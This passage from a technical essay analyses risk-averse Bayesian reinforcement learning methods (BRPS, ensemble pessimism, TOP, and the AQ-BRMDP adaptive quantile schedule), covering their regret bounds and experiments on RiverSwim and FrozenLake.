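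The paper has no regret bound for BRPS itself in MDPs. Its bandit analysis compares the sampled value function with the exact one, but the nested CVaR prevents this comparison in MDPs, and the analysis could not determine how much the algorithm explores. The MDP theorem applies instead to a variant with an added exploration bonus, and bounds its ordinary regret by roughly $S^{3/2}\sqrt{T}/(1-\gamma)^2$, ignoring logarithms. The number of actions $A$ appears only inside a logarithm. The known lower bound for discounted MDPs grows like $\sqrt{A}$, so the stated bound cannot be right when there are very many actions and is probably missing a factor.

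### Tests of BRPS

Wang and Zhou compared BRPS with Thompson sampling over 200 runs of a test with ten arms and three-dimensional contexts. BRPS had lower ordinary regret than Thompson sampling at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it had the lowest regret of all after about 50,000 steps but the highest after 200,000. Widening the posterior, as the bound on ordinary regret requires, made both algorithms perform much worse because they explored too much.

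The second test used FrozenLake, with a discount factor of 0.8, episodes of ten steps and 500 runs, and varied the probability that an attempt to leave a hole succeeds. BRPS had lower regret than Thompson sampling at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the four levels tested, the best was 0.2 when attempts succeeded 60% or 80% of the time, 0.1 when they succeeded 20% of the time, and 0.01 when they succeeded 10% of the time, which means ten attempts on average to leave a hole. Very cautious agents could again do well early and have high regret later.

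| Level α | Environments drawn per episode | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Thompson sampling) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 253 |

Each additional environment adds about 2.5 seconds. At a success rate of 10%, the 0.01 level had only slightly lower regret than the 0.1 level but took more than seven times as long.

In the FrozenLake test, a lower $\alpha$ always came with more draws, so the results cannot separate the effect of caution from that of reduced sampling noise. Varying the number of draws at a fixed $\alpha$ would show how much each effect contributes. In the bandit, no mistake is permanent, and part of the advantage over Thompson sampling may come from exploring less. Wang and Zhou attribute the results partly to a preference for exploitation.

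### Neural agents

Large or continuous state spaces usually require a neural network to represent the values, and computing an exact posterior over a network's weights is impractical. Song and colleagues avoid this problem in a version of FrozenLake with continuous positions by using a network only for the action values. They confine the uncertainty to a simple model of movement, which has an exact posterior over its unknown parameters (the slipping probabilities, the chance of leaving a hole and the range of step lengths). The agent computes each backup under up to 800 draws of these parameters and trains the network towards the $\alpha$-quantile of the results, which takes about four times as long as posterior sampling.

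The exact posterior is available because the simulator records the actual direction and length of each step. A real robot might observe only its new position. The method also needs an expectation over random outcomes for each draw of the parameters, which Song and colleagues estimate by simulation.

If an agent simulates too few transitions per draw, randomness in the transitions affects the quantile. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or 10, and the agent knows that the two are equally likely. If it averages 25 simulated transitions per draw, the averages have a standard deviation of 1. Their 0.1-quantile is about 3.7 instead of 5, even though the agent has nothing left to learn about the action.

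An ensemble does not need a model of the environment. The agent trains several value networks with different random starting weights, and often on different samples of its data. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where data are scarce. With $\bar Q$ for the mean of their values and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, the agent scores an action as

$$\bar Q(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a).$$

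If the networks were draws from a normal posterior, $\beta$ would correspond to $z_\alpha$. A coefficient of −1.28, for instance, would give the 0.1-quantile.

Many algorithms for continuous control, such as making simulated robots walk, train two value networks and use the lower value. This is equivalent to setting $\beta = -1$, because the standard deviation of two values is half the difference between them. If the networks were independent posterior draws, this would be the same as using the lower of two draws in BRPS. However, this pessimism is usually meant to correct approximation errors. Choosing the action with the highest score turns these errors into an upward bias, which repeated backups spread to other states.

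The meaning of $\sigma$ depends on the networks' training targets. If each network uses its own values for the next states, it behaves somewhat like one sampled environment, and the spread reflects uncertainty about the whole policy. If all the networks train towards a shared target that already includes $\beta\sigma$, the adjustments add up from step to step, as in a nested criterion. On the robot's 16-district route, with a mean value of 80, the same coefficient of −1.28 ideally gives about 70 with separate targets and about 41 with shared ones.

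### Letting a bandit choose the coefficient

In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) found that the best degree of optimism differs between tasks and changes during learning. Their method, TOP, chooses the degree with a multi-armed bandit. Each arm is a degree of optimism, and the bandit learns which one to use from the returns of whole episodes. Adding TOP to popular algorithms gave the best results of the time. Bharadwaj, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2023) followed up on the method in *Continuous Tactical Optimism and Pessimism*.

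TOP can adapt to a task without a preset schedule. But *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the bandit gets only one signal per episode, which limits the number of degrees of pessimism it can try. An immediate improvement in return may also be a poor guide to what helps learning in the long run. On the simulated walking tasks Walker and Ant, moderate pessimism worked well, but the bandit did not find it in the time available.

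That paper's alternative is to estimate the bias of the value estimates after every training step and adjust the penalty to reduce it. In a comparison on three control tasks, using the same underlying algorithm, this did visibly better than the bandit. However, the two methods have different aims. Removing bias makes the value estimates more accurate, but a designer who wants protection from uncertainty needs deliberately low estimates.

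An agent can also use optimism and pessimism at the same time. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an algorithm with a learner, an opponent, and a probabilistic model that predicts the next state with a mean and a spread. The algorithm evaluates policies twice, adjusting the predictions by a multiple of the spread, once to make the return as high as possible and once to make it as low as possible. It uses the high estimate to choose the learner's policy and the low one to choose the opponent's. The learner therefore explores what might work well while training against an opponent that prepares it for bad conditions.

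### How well an ensemble represents uncertainty

For $\beta$ to work like a quantile level, the ensemble must be calibrated, meaning that at the setting for $\alpha = 0.9$, its scores should be above the true values about 90% of the time. This is difficult with a small ensemble because the standard deviation estimated from five independent, normally distributed values is typically off by about a third. Real networks are also not independent, since they usually share an architecture and much of their data, so their estimates can be close together but wrong.

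The problem is worst where the agent has seen only one kind of outcome. Suppose the robot's first three tours all fail. With a uniform prior, the posterior for $p$ is Beta(1, 4), and the 0.99-quantile of the value of touring is 4.6, enough to make the robot try again. If an ensemble instead learns from random resamples of the same three tours, every resample contains only failures, so every network that fits its data predicts a value of 0 for touring. The ensemble's spread is then zero, so no value of $\beta$ will make the robot tour again.

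As a remedy, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes adding a different random function to each network and keeping it fixed throughout training. The networks can then disagree where data are scarce, much as draws from a prior would. The designer has to choose the scale of these functions, which determines how much uncertainty the agent starts with.

A bandit that chooses $\beta$, like the one in TOP, can compensate for some calibration errors. If the spread is half what it should be everywhere, doubling $\beta$ corrects the error. But if the spread is about right for familiar actions and far too small for unfamiliar ones, no single value of $\beta$ is right for both.

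## Changing the quantile during learning, and what is proved about it

A designer can also change the degree of optimism with a formula instead of a bandit. Song and colleagues do this in adaptive quantile BR-MDP (AQ-BRMDP), which gives each state-action pair its own quantile level and recomputes the levels as the agent collects data. The levels start low and later rise for pairs that the agent neglects, so a cautious agent can escape a self-confirming trap.

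### Pseudo-episodes

AQ-BRMDP learns from one continuous stream of experience, which has no natural points at which to replan. Replanning after every step would take a lot of computation, while replanning at long fixed intervals would leave new data unused. Song and colleagues therefore have the agent replan at random times, using a method from *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022). After each step, the agent keeps its current policy with probability $\gamma$ and replans with probability $1-\gamma$. The steps between one replanning and the next form a pseudo-episode.

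A pseudo-episode lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$. It lasts more than $i$ steps with probability $\gamma^i$, which is also the weight that discounting gives to a reward $i$ steps ahead. If $L$ is the random length, then for any sequence of rewards

$$\mathbb{E}_L\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} r_i\Big] = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i .$$

So the plain sum of rewards in a pseudo-episode is, on average, the discounted return of the policy that the agent follows.

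Xu and colleagues developed the method for posterior sampling and called it Continuing PSRL. An earlier algorithm replanned whenever the visit count of some state-action pair doubled, which is impractical if the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Continuing PSRL did about as well as that algorithm on a six-state version of RiverSwim without resets. Song and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as a fixed part of the problem, whereas Xu and colleagues treat it as a setting of the agent and raise it over time, because they measure success by the average reward per step.

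AQ-BRMDP reintroduces visit counts by making its quantile levels depend on them. Exact counts are unavailable in the version with continuous positions, so Song and colleagues replace an action's count with the inverse of the spread of its backups across posterior draws. They also cap the quantile level at 0.95 in that version.

### The schedule

At the start of pseudo-episode $k$, the agent updates its Dirichlet posterior and computes a level for every state-action pair:

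$$\alpha_k(s,a) = \max\big\{1-\delta\, r_k(s,a)\, g_k,\ \underline{\alpha}\big\}, \qquad r_k(s,a) = \frac{N_k^+(s,a)}{\bar N_k^+}, \qquad g_k = \frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

It then uses value iteration to solve the quantile BR-MDP with these levels and follows the resulting policy until the pseudo-episode ends. Value iteration still converges when actions have different levels, because the contraction argument applies to each action separately.

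The floor $\underline{\alpha}$ is the lowest level the agent can use, and the designer sets it according to how much caution is enough. $N_k^+$ is the pair's visit count, or 1 if the pair is untried, and $\bar N_k^+$ is its average over all pairs. The ratio $r_k$ is therefore 1 for a pair with an average number of visits and close to 0 for one with far fewer. The factor $g_k$ is the same for all pairs and rises from 0.69 to a peak of 1.04 in the fourth pseudo-episode, then falls to 0.53 by the hundredth. The sensitivity $\delta$ multiplies both, so a larger $\delta$ keeps the levels low for longer.

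The delivery robot stopped touring after eight tours, six of them successful. Touring beats local work only at levels above 0.23, so with a fixed level of 0.2 the robot would stay at the depot permanently. Under the schedule, local work raises the average visit count while the count for touring stays at 8. With $\delta = 5$ and a floor of 0.2, the level for touring passes 0.23 after about 110 steps of local work, and the robot makes a ninth tour. If that tour fails, touring beats local work only at levels above 0.38, and the robot works locally for about 35 more steps before trying again.

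Bayes-UCB also returns to neglected arms, but it starts out optimistic, whereas AQ-BRMDP can start at the floor.

### Where caution ends in RiverSwim

RiverSwim-6 is a chain of six states with two actions each, so it has 12 state-action pairs. The agent starts at the left end, where it can collect a reward of 0.005 per step, and the reward at the right end is 1. Song and colleagues use $\delta = 5$, a floor of 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.9$ in a run of 4,500 steps, or about 450 pseudo-episodes. The table gives the levels from their formula, and its last column extends the run to about 100,000 steps.

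| Visits relative to the average | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 150 | k = 450 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One half | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| One quarter | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| One tenth | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| One hundredth | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

A pair with an average number of visits stays at the floor for the whole run. By the end, only pairs with fewer than about 31% of the average number of visits have passed the median. A pair with average visits would pass the median after roughly 98,000 steps, about 22 times the length of the run.

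Untried pairs leave the floor much sooner. If the agent stays at the left end and always takes the same action there, the other 11 pairs leave the floor after about 70 steps, pass the median after about 110 and reach 0.9 after about 410. These figures are calculated from the formula, with pseudo-episodes of average length.

Song and colleagues describe the schedule as cautious early and more exploratory later. In RiverSwim-6, how far caution relaxes depends more on the state-action pair than on elapsed time. Over the run, $g_k$ falls to about a third of its peak, while $r_k$ for an untried pair can fall from 1 to below 0.003. The agent can therefore be strongly optimistic about one action while remaining at the floor for another in the same state.

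The floor has little effect on the pairs that stay there longest. By the end of the run, the average pair has 375 visits, and a level of 0.2 lowers its estimated next-state value by only about 4% of that value's standard deviation. A low level has a large effect only on pairs with little data, and those pairs' levels rise first. Effective caution about untried actions may therefore last for only about the first hundred steps.

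### Regret against two standards

Song and colleagues prove bounds on two kinds of regret. True regret is ordinary Bayesian regret, measured against the best policy in the true environment. For $T \ge S^2A$, the bound is

$$\mathrm{BR}(T) \le \tilde O\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{\delta SA\sqrt T + \gamma\sqrt{SAT\,\ln\frac{e}{1-\underline{\alpha}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

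Cautious regret uses the agent's own posterior and the floor level for both sides of the comparison. Its gap in pseudo-episode $k$ is $V^*_{\phi_k,\underline{\alpha}}(s_t) - V^{\pi_k}_{\phi_k,\underline{\alpha}}(s_t)$, the best nested value at the floor minus the nested value of the policy that the agent follows. The bound is

$$\mathrm{BR\text{-}R}(T) \le \tilde O\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{SAT\,\ln\frac{1}{\min\{\underline{\alpha},\,1-\underline{\alpha}\}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3}\right).$$

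With everything else fixed, both bounds grow like $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms.

Cautious regret, like the Bayesian risk regret of BRPS, can be zero even if the agent never finds the best policy. For cautious regret, this can happen when the agent always uses the floor level. AQ-BRMDP incurs some cautious regret so that its true regret grows more slowly than $T$.

The bound on cautious regret provides little evidence that AQ-BRMDP is cautious, because $\delta$ affects it only through a logarithm. A designer could make $\delta$ small enough to put most levels near 1 from the start, and the bound would hardly change. The bound also holds in the long run for an optimistic agent, because the choice of level matters less as the posterior narrows. The benchmark also changes with the posterior, unlike the benchmark in online robust learning, which is the worst-case value over a fixed set.

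### How the proof works

The proof begins by showing that the agent's value function $V_k$ is usually at least as high as $V^*$. For each pair, the agent replaces the unknown true expectation of $V_k$ by a posterior quantile. Suppose that none of these quantiles is below the corresponding true expectation. Let $d$ be the largest excess of $V^*$ over $V_k$ in any state, and consider the truly best action $a$ in that state. Then

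$$V^*(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*] \le r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_k] + \gamma d \le V_k(s) + \gamma d .$$

This gives $d \le \gamma d$, which is impossible for a positive $d$, so $V_k$ is at least $V^*$ in every state.

For one state-action pair, the posterior probability that the quantile is too low is at most $1-\alpha_k(s,a)$, which is at most $\delta r_k(s,a) g_k$. The ratios $r_k$ add up to the number of pairs, $SA$, however the agent has divided its visits, so the probability that any quantile is too low is at most $\delta SA\,g_k$. This bound tends to zero, so optimism eventually holds with probability close to 1.

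When optimism fails, the gap at each step is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a pseudo-episode has $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. A failure therefore costs at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in expected regret. Adding these costs over at most $T$ pseudo-episodes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{\delta SA\,g_k}{(1-\gamma)^2} \le 2\ln(2T)\,\frac{\delta SA\sqrt T}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is the $\delta$ term in the bound on true regret. This is also why the schedule contains $\sqrt k$. If $g_k$ fell more slowly than this, the sum would grow faster than $\sqrt T$ by more than a logarithm.

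The bound on cautious regret has no $\delta$ term because optimism always holds for this form of regret. Every level is at or above the floor, and raising the level never lowers a quantile, so $V_k$ is always at least the best nested value at the floor.

When $V_k$ is at least $V^*$, the regret at a step is at most $V_k(s) - V^{\pi_k}(s)$, the amount by which the agent overestimates its own policy. Song and colleagues reduce this to one-step errors. Let $b_i$ be the one-step adjustment at the $i$-th step of the pseudo-episode, the quantile of the next-state value minus its true expectation. Then

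$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{L_k}\big(V_k(s_i)-V^{\pi_k}(s_i)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{L_k} i\,\gamma\, b_i\Big].$$

The factor $i$ appears because an error at step $i$ affects the estimated value at that step and at every earlier step of the pseudo-episode. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights $i$ add up to 100 on average, compared with 10 if each error counted once.

Each one-step error shrinks like one over the square root of the pair's visit count. The finite-sample bound for Dirichlet quantiles provides this, and raising the level towards 1 adds only a logarithmic factor. If $N_t$ is the visit count of the pair that the agent uses at step $t$, and $N(s,a)$ a pair's count at the end, then

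$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_t}} \le 2\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{N(s,a)} \le 2\sqrt{SAT},$$

leaving aside first visits, where the count is zero. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is tight when the agent visits all pairs equally often. For the 12 pairs and 4,500 steps of RiverSwim-6, the right-hand side is 465, or about 0.1 per step.

The agent updates its visit counts only between pseudo-episodes, so it may act on an outdated count. This matters if visits to a state-action pair more than double within one pseudo-episode, which can happen only a limited number of times for each pair. Song and colleagues bound the loss from these cases separately, which gives the term $SA/(1-\gamma)^3$.

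### Comparison with posterior sampling

With $\delta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$, the $\delta$ term has the same order as the term from one-step errors, $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The remaining term is no larger once $T$ reaches $SA\max\{S, 1/(1-\gamma)^2\}$, which is 1,200 steps for RiverSwim-6. Song and colleagues compare the result with the bound of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ that Osband and Van Roy proved for PSRL in episodes of $H$ steps. Both bounds depend on states, actions and time in the same way.

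If we take $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the counterpart of $H$, the bound for AQ-BRMDP has one more factor of the horizon. Song and colleagues attribute this to how they count regret. Regret in episodic problems includes the value gap once per episode, at the start, and Xu and colleagues count it the same way for pseudo-episodes in part of their analysis. AQ-BRMDP's regret includes a gap at every step, and each gap already covers the whole discounted future.

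The counting does not explain all of the difference. Ma and Lee's near-optimal bound for EUBRL also adds up a gap at every step, but grows only like $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$. AQ-BRMDP's bound is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which is 3.2 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The first regret bound for PSRL, in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, holds for any prior but grows in proportion to $S$. Osband and Van Roy reduced this to $\sqrt S$ for independent Dirichlet priors on the transitions. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that unmodified PSRL has Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ over $K$ episodes under any prior, even one in which data about one action carry information about others. Since $T = HK$, this is again $H\sqrt{SAT}$, but here the transition kernel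 may differ from one step of the episode to the next, so the agent has more to learn. No algorithm can have a better leading rate under every prior for such problems.

PSRL's value function depends on the same random kernel whose error Goo and Hong need to bound, so an inequality for one fixed value function does not apply. An inequality that holds for all value functions at once adds a factor of $\sqrt S$. They therefore compare both the sampled kernel and the true kernel with the observed transition frequencies. This confines the extra factor to a term involving the difference between the two value functions, and they bound the variance of that difference by the one-step errors and the regret itself. AQ-BRMDP avoids the problem because, given the data, its exact value function $V_k$ is fixed and the true kernel has a known Dirichlet posterior. However, that argument requires a Dirichlet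 posterior, while the result for PSRL holds for any prior.

### Averages over the prior

All these bounds are on Bayesian regret. Osband and Van Roy point out that a frequentist bound, which holds in each environment separately, implies the same Bayesian bound for any prior on those environments, but that the converse does not hold in general.

*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* gives a partial converse. If the average regret is at most $B$, then by Markov's inequality the environments in which expected regret exceeds $100B$ have a total prior probability of at most 1%. The same inequality limits the regret in any single environment that has positive prior probability. A Dirichlet prior is continuous and gives every single environment probability zero, so the inequality can be applied only to groups of environments.

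RiverSwim-6 shows how weak this can be. Its left action always moves the agent one state to the left, or keeps it at the left end. Under a uniform Dirichlet prior over six next states, the probability that a given state has at least a 95% chance of being next is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. The prior probability that the left action is this close to RiverSwim's in all six states is about $10^{-39}$. The average over the prior could therefore stay small even if AQ-BRMDP failed completely in all such environments.

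Song and colleagues defend Bayesian regret as the natural measure here because the agent's whole method depends on its posterior. This is reasonable if the prior reflects real knowledge, for example about which transitions are physically possible. It is less convincing if the designer chose a uniform prior for convenience.

### The setting for low regret removes the caution

A larger $\delta$ increases both caution and the bound on true regret. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest $\delta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$ for designers who do not need extra early caution. This is about 0.29 for RiverSwim-6, but they use 5 in the experiment. With the smaller value, their formula gives an average pair a level of 0.80 in the first pseudo-episode, a low of about 0.70 in the fourth, and 0.91 by the end of the run.

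An untried pair never has a lower level than an average pair, so the agent is optimistic about untried actions from the start. In the fourth pseudo-episode, only pairs with more than 1.7 times the average number of visits are below the median. The remaining caution applies to the actions the agent knows best, which reverses the purpose of a low quantile.

The conflict is greater in larger environments because $1/\sqrt{SA}$ is smaller. The table compares the settings in Song and colleagues' three finite-state experiments, including a variant of FrozenLake with a risky shortcut. The last column gives the lowest level that an average pair would reach with $\delta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$.

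| Environment | Pairs | δ in the experiment | 1/√(SA) | Lowest average level with 1/√(SA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim-6 | 12 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| RiverSwim-10 | 20 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| FrozenLake variant | 64 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The experiments therefore use values 17 to 80 times as large as the one that matches PSRL's rate. The general bound still grows like $\sqrt T$ for these values, but with a much larger constant. $\delta$ would have to be at least about 1.2 to put an average pair at a floor of 0.2 in the first pseudo-episode.

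The conflict arises because one parameter controls both the early levels and how fast the levels rise much later. A designer could avoid it by keeping every level at the floor for a fixed number of pseudo-episodes and using $\delta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$ afterwards. By the argument in the proof, each cautious pseudo-episode adds at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the expected regret. For $\gamma = 0.9$, fifty of them would add at most 5,000, however long the run lasts, so the $\sqrt{SAT}$ rate would still hold.

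### The size of the guarantee

Song and colleagues also give a bound with all its constants. The values below are calculated from it for the RiverSwim-6 experiment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap at any step is at most 10, so no algorithm's regret can exceed 45,000 in 4,500 steps.

| Part of the bound on true regret | Value for RiverSwim-6 |
|---|---|
| Failures of optimism (the δ term) | 7.3 million |
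| One-step errors | 13.6 million |
| Outdated visit counts | 26.8 million |
| Largest possible regret | 45,000 |

The total is about a thousand times the largest possible regret. The $\delta$ term is about 160 times that maximum, and each of the other two parts is also far above it. With $\delta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$, the $\delta$ term falls to about 420,000, which is still too large to be informative. The bound drops below the maximum only after about 6.6 billion steps with $\delta = 5$, or about 2.9 billion with $\delta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$.

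Some of this looseness is avoidable. The proof sums possible failures over $T$ pseudo-episodes, although the run has only about $(1-\gamma)T$. Counting 450 instead of 4,500 reduces the $\delta$ term to about 1.2 million. But the bound on the probability of failure, $\delta SA\,g_k$, stays above 1 for about 725,000 pseudo-episodes, far longer than the run. Replacing it with 1 makes the term exactly 45,000, so for this run the optimism argument does not improve on the trivial maximum.

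The regret bound for posterior sampling has a similar problem on short runs. The bound of Goo and Hong includes a term of order $S^2AH^2$ that does not depend on the number of episodes. For six states, two actions, ten steps and 450 episodes, this term is 7,200 even without its constant and logarithms, while the largest possible regret is 4,500. Regret bounds for such algorithms mainly describe how regret grows in very long runs, and actual regret can be far smaller than the bound.

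### Regret and early safety

A regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ does not limit how badly the agent behaves at the start. Suppose an agent has the largest possible gap, 10, on each of its first 1,000 steps and then acts optimally for the rest of a million steps. Its regret is 10,000, which is only $10\sqrt T$. An agent with a gap of 0.01 at every step would have the same regret. Both agents satisfy the same bound, although the difference between them could be decisive in a public health programme.

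AQ-BRMDP is cautious early on because its initial quantile levels are low, and the regret theorem does not measure this caution. In many cases, the schedule only postpones a risk. In the earlier example, a risky action has a 20% chance of leading to a permanent bad state. With $\delta = 5$ and a floor of 0.2, AQ-BRMDP avoids this action at first, but the action's level rises while it remains untried. With pseudo-episodes of average length, the level exceeds the floor after about 40 steps. The quantile then jumps from the bad outcome to the good one, and the agent takes the risk. The probability of the permanent bad state is still 20%, because the agent has learned nothing about the action in the meantime.

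The same rule lets the agent escape the self-confirming trap. The agent starts to explore after about 60 steps and loses little if exploring turns out badly. The schedule cannot distinguish the two situations, because visit counts don't show whether a mistake is reversible. Waiting helps only if the agent learns something relevant from other actions, which is impossible with separate Dirichlet posteriors.

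The result on nested values and whole-policy quantiles gives a guarantee for early policies. If all levels are at a floor of 0.2 and the environment has six states, the policy's true value is at least its nested value with a guaranteed posterior probability of $0.8^6$, or 26%. With 16 states, the guarantee falls to 3%. The actual probability is often much higher with smooth posteriors, but guaranteeing 90% with six states would require a floor of about 0.017. The guarantee also weakens as soon as the levels rise for actions the policy uses.

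## Tests of the changing quantile

The regret bounds for AQ-BRMDP are too loose to predict anything about runs of a few thousand steps, so the evidence for the algorithm comes largely from experiments. Song and colleagues tested it in RiverSwim, where an agent has to explore persistently, and in FrozenLake with a risky shortcut. They also adapted it to a version of FrozenLake with continuous positions.

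In the finite environments, the researchers compared the changing-quantile agent with Continuing PSRL and with three agents that keep the quantile level fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. All five agents know the rewards, start from a uniform Dirichlet prior and replan at random times with the same average spacing, so differences in the results come from how they use the posterior. Each run lasts 4,500 steps, and the plots show averages over 100 runs with 95% confidence intervals.

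Continuing PSRL is a reasonable baseline. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, the original PSRL had far lower regret on RiverSwim than UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm. Xu and colleagues found that their continuing version clearly beat an earlier one that doubles the time between draws.

### RiverSwim

RiverSwim is a chain of states in a river that flows to the left. Swimming left always succeeds, but swimming right often fails. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes the standard six-state version, in which an attempt to swim right moves the agent forward with probability 0.40 in the first state and 0.35 further along. Otherwise the agent stays where it is or drifts back. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0.005, and gets no sign of progress until it reaches the reward of 1 at the right end.

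Suppose the current carries the agent back on 5% of its attempts to swim right. If the agent always tries to swim right, it reaches the far end after about 16 steps with six states and 29 with ten. An agent that chooses directions at random needs about 940 steps with six states and 77,000 with ten, because one step to the left undoes about three attempts to swim right. With ten states, it would rarely see the large reward within 4,500 steps.

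Discounting also reduces the value of the long swim. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, a single reward of 1 at the far end is worth about 0.23 from the start with six states and 0.07 with ten, while collecting the small reward forever is worth 0.05. So with ten states, the agent gains little from reaching the far end once, and most of the benefit comes from staying there.

AQ-BRMDP had lower regret than Continuing PSRL in both rivers. Its average reward over the latest 100 steps rose sooner, and it spent more time near the right end, especially in the ten-state river. In the six-state river, the agent with its quantile level fixed at 0.1 had the highest regret of the fixed-level agents. It stayed near the start and earned little more than 0.005 per step, while the agent fixed at 0.5 reached the right end more often. In the ten-state river, all three fixed-level agents stayed near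 the start, and their regret grew almost linearly.

These results fit the self-confirming trap, although the fixed-level agents probably try swimming right a few times before they fall into it. Under the uniform prior, an untried action is equally likely to lead to any state, including the far end. With ten states and no data, an agent at level 0.1 values an untried action at about 0.10, twice the value of the small reward, and an agent at the median values it at 0.67. Both should therefore swim right at first. They stop once they learn from the data that no action near the start leads straight to the reward at the far end, and they then stay where they are for the small reward.

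AQ-BRMDP escapes the trap because, unlike the fixed-level agents, it raises the quantile level for actions it neglects. Suppose the agent stays at the left end of the ten-state river, where $\delta = 10$, and repeats one action. Under the schedule's formula, the level for an untried action rises above its floor of 0.2 after about 190 steps and passes the median after about 290.

AQ-BRMDP may outperform Continuing PSRL for a different reason. With a discount factor of 0.9, Continuing PSRL draws a new environment every ten steps on average, and it keeps the same draw for 29 steps only about 5% of the time. If swimming right is optimal under one draw but not the next, the agent turns back partway. AQ-BRMDP replans just as often, but its plan changes only when its data or its levels change, so it is more likely to finish the swim.

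Xu and colleagues treat the time between draws as an adjustable setting. Their regret theorem uses an average of $\sqrt{T/(SA)}$ steps, which is 19 for the six-state river and 15 for the ten-state one. Testing Continuing PSRL with less frequent draws but the same planning discount factor of 0.9 would show how much of its disadvantage comes from frequent redrawing.

### A risky shortcut

The second environment is a four-by-four grid of ice, with squares numbered from 0 at the top left to 15 at the bottom right. The agent starts at square 0, receives a reward of 1 for reaching square 15, and then restarts on a random safe square. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.5 and slips to each side with probability 0.25. Four squares are holes, and each attempt to leave one succeeds with probability 0.2.

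The shortcut begins at square 2, in the top row. If the agent chooses to move down there, it either jumps to square 10, two moves from the goal, or lands in the hole at square 5. Song and colleagues tested failure rates of 70% and 90%. The agent does not know any transition probabilities, including these rates. The discount factor is 0.8.

At both failure rates, all the quantile agents had lower regret than Continuing PSRL. A fixed level of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, and in some cases better than 0.1. Regret is therefore not monotone in $\alpha$, since some caution reduced it but too much could increase it.

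The researchers attribute the advantage over posterior sampling to how the methods handle the shortcut. A draw from the posterior may understate the chance of falling into the hole, and the agent then heads for square 2 and often gets stuck. A low quantile gives the poorly known shortcut a low score, so the agent tends to avoid it.

However, this explanation seems incomplete given the rules of the environment. An agent needs five attempts on average to leave a hole, but it leaves in the direction it chose, without slipping. The hole at square 5 also lies between the start and the goal. Solving the Bellman equations for the true environment at a failure rate of 70% gives a value of about 0.17 for that hole and 0.12 for the start. The table gives the value of square 2 with and without the shortcut, assuming the agent otherwise acts optimally.

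| Shortcut fails | Value if the agent takes it | Value if the agent never takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 90% of the time | 0.17 | 0.18 |

At a failure rate of 70%, taking the shortcut is the best action on its square. It stops being worthwhile only at about 87%, and at 90% the loss from taking it is small. At 70%, the routes from the start towards the shortcut and down the left side are about equally good. Avoiding the shortcut therefore cannot be the main reason the quantile agents had lower regret at that rate.

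It seems likelier that posterior sampling explores too much. Under the prior, each of the 64 state-action pairs has 16 possible next states, so almost every draw makes some rarely tried action look good. With a discount factor of 0.8, Continuing PSRL also draws a new environment every five steps on average, and even the shortest route to the goal takes five moves.

AQ-BRMDP behaves much like a fixed-level agent in this environment. With $\delta = 10$, a pair with an average number of visits stays at the floor of 0.2 for the whole run, and at the end only pairs with fewer than about 14 visits have levels above the median. Its low regret is therefore consistent with the good results at 0.3. Song and colleagues report that it beat Continuing PSRL but do not claim that it beat the best fixed level here.

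AQ-BRMDP also had lower cautious regret than Continuing PSRL. This is less surprising, because Continuing PSRL does not try to maximize a low quantile.

### Measuring robustness

To check whether the policies were robust during learning, Song and colleagues estimated the whole-policy 0.1-quantile of each agent's current policy every 200 steps, using 147 kernels from that agent's posterior. An estimate of x means that, under the agent's posterior, the policy has about a 90% probability of being worth at least x.

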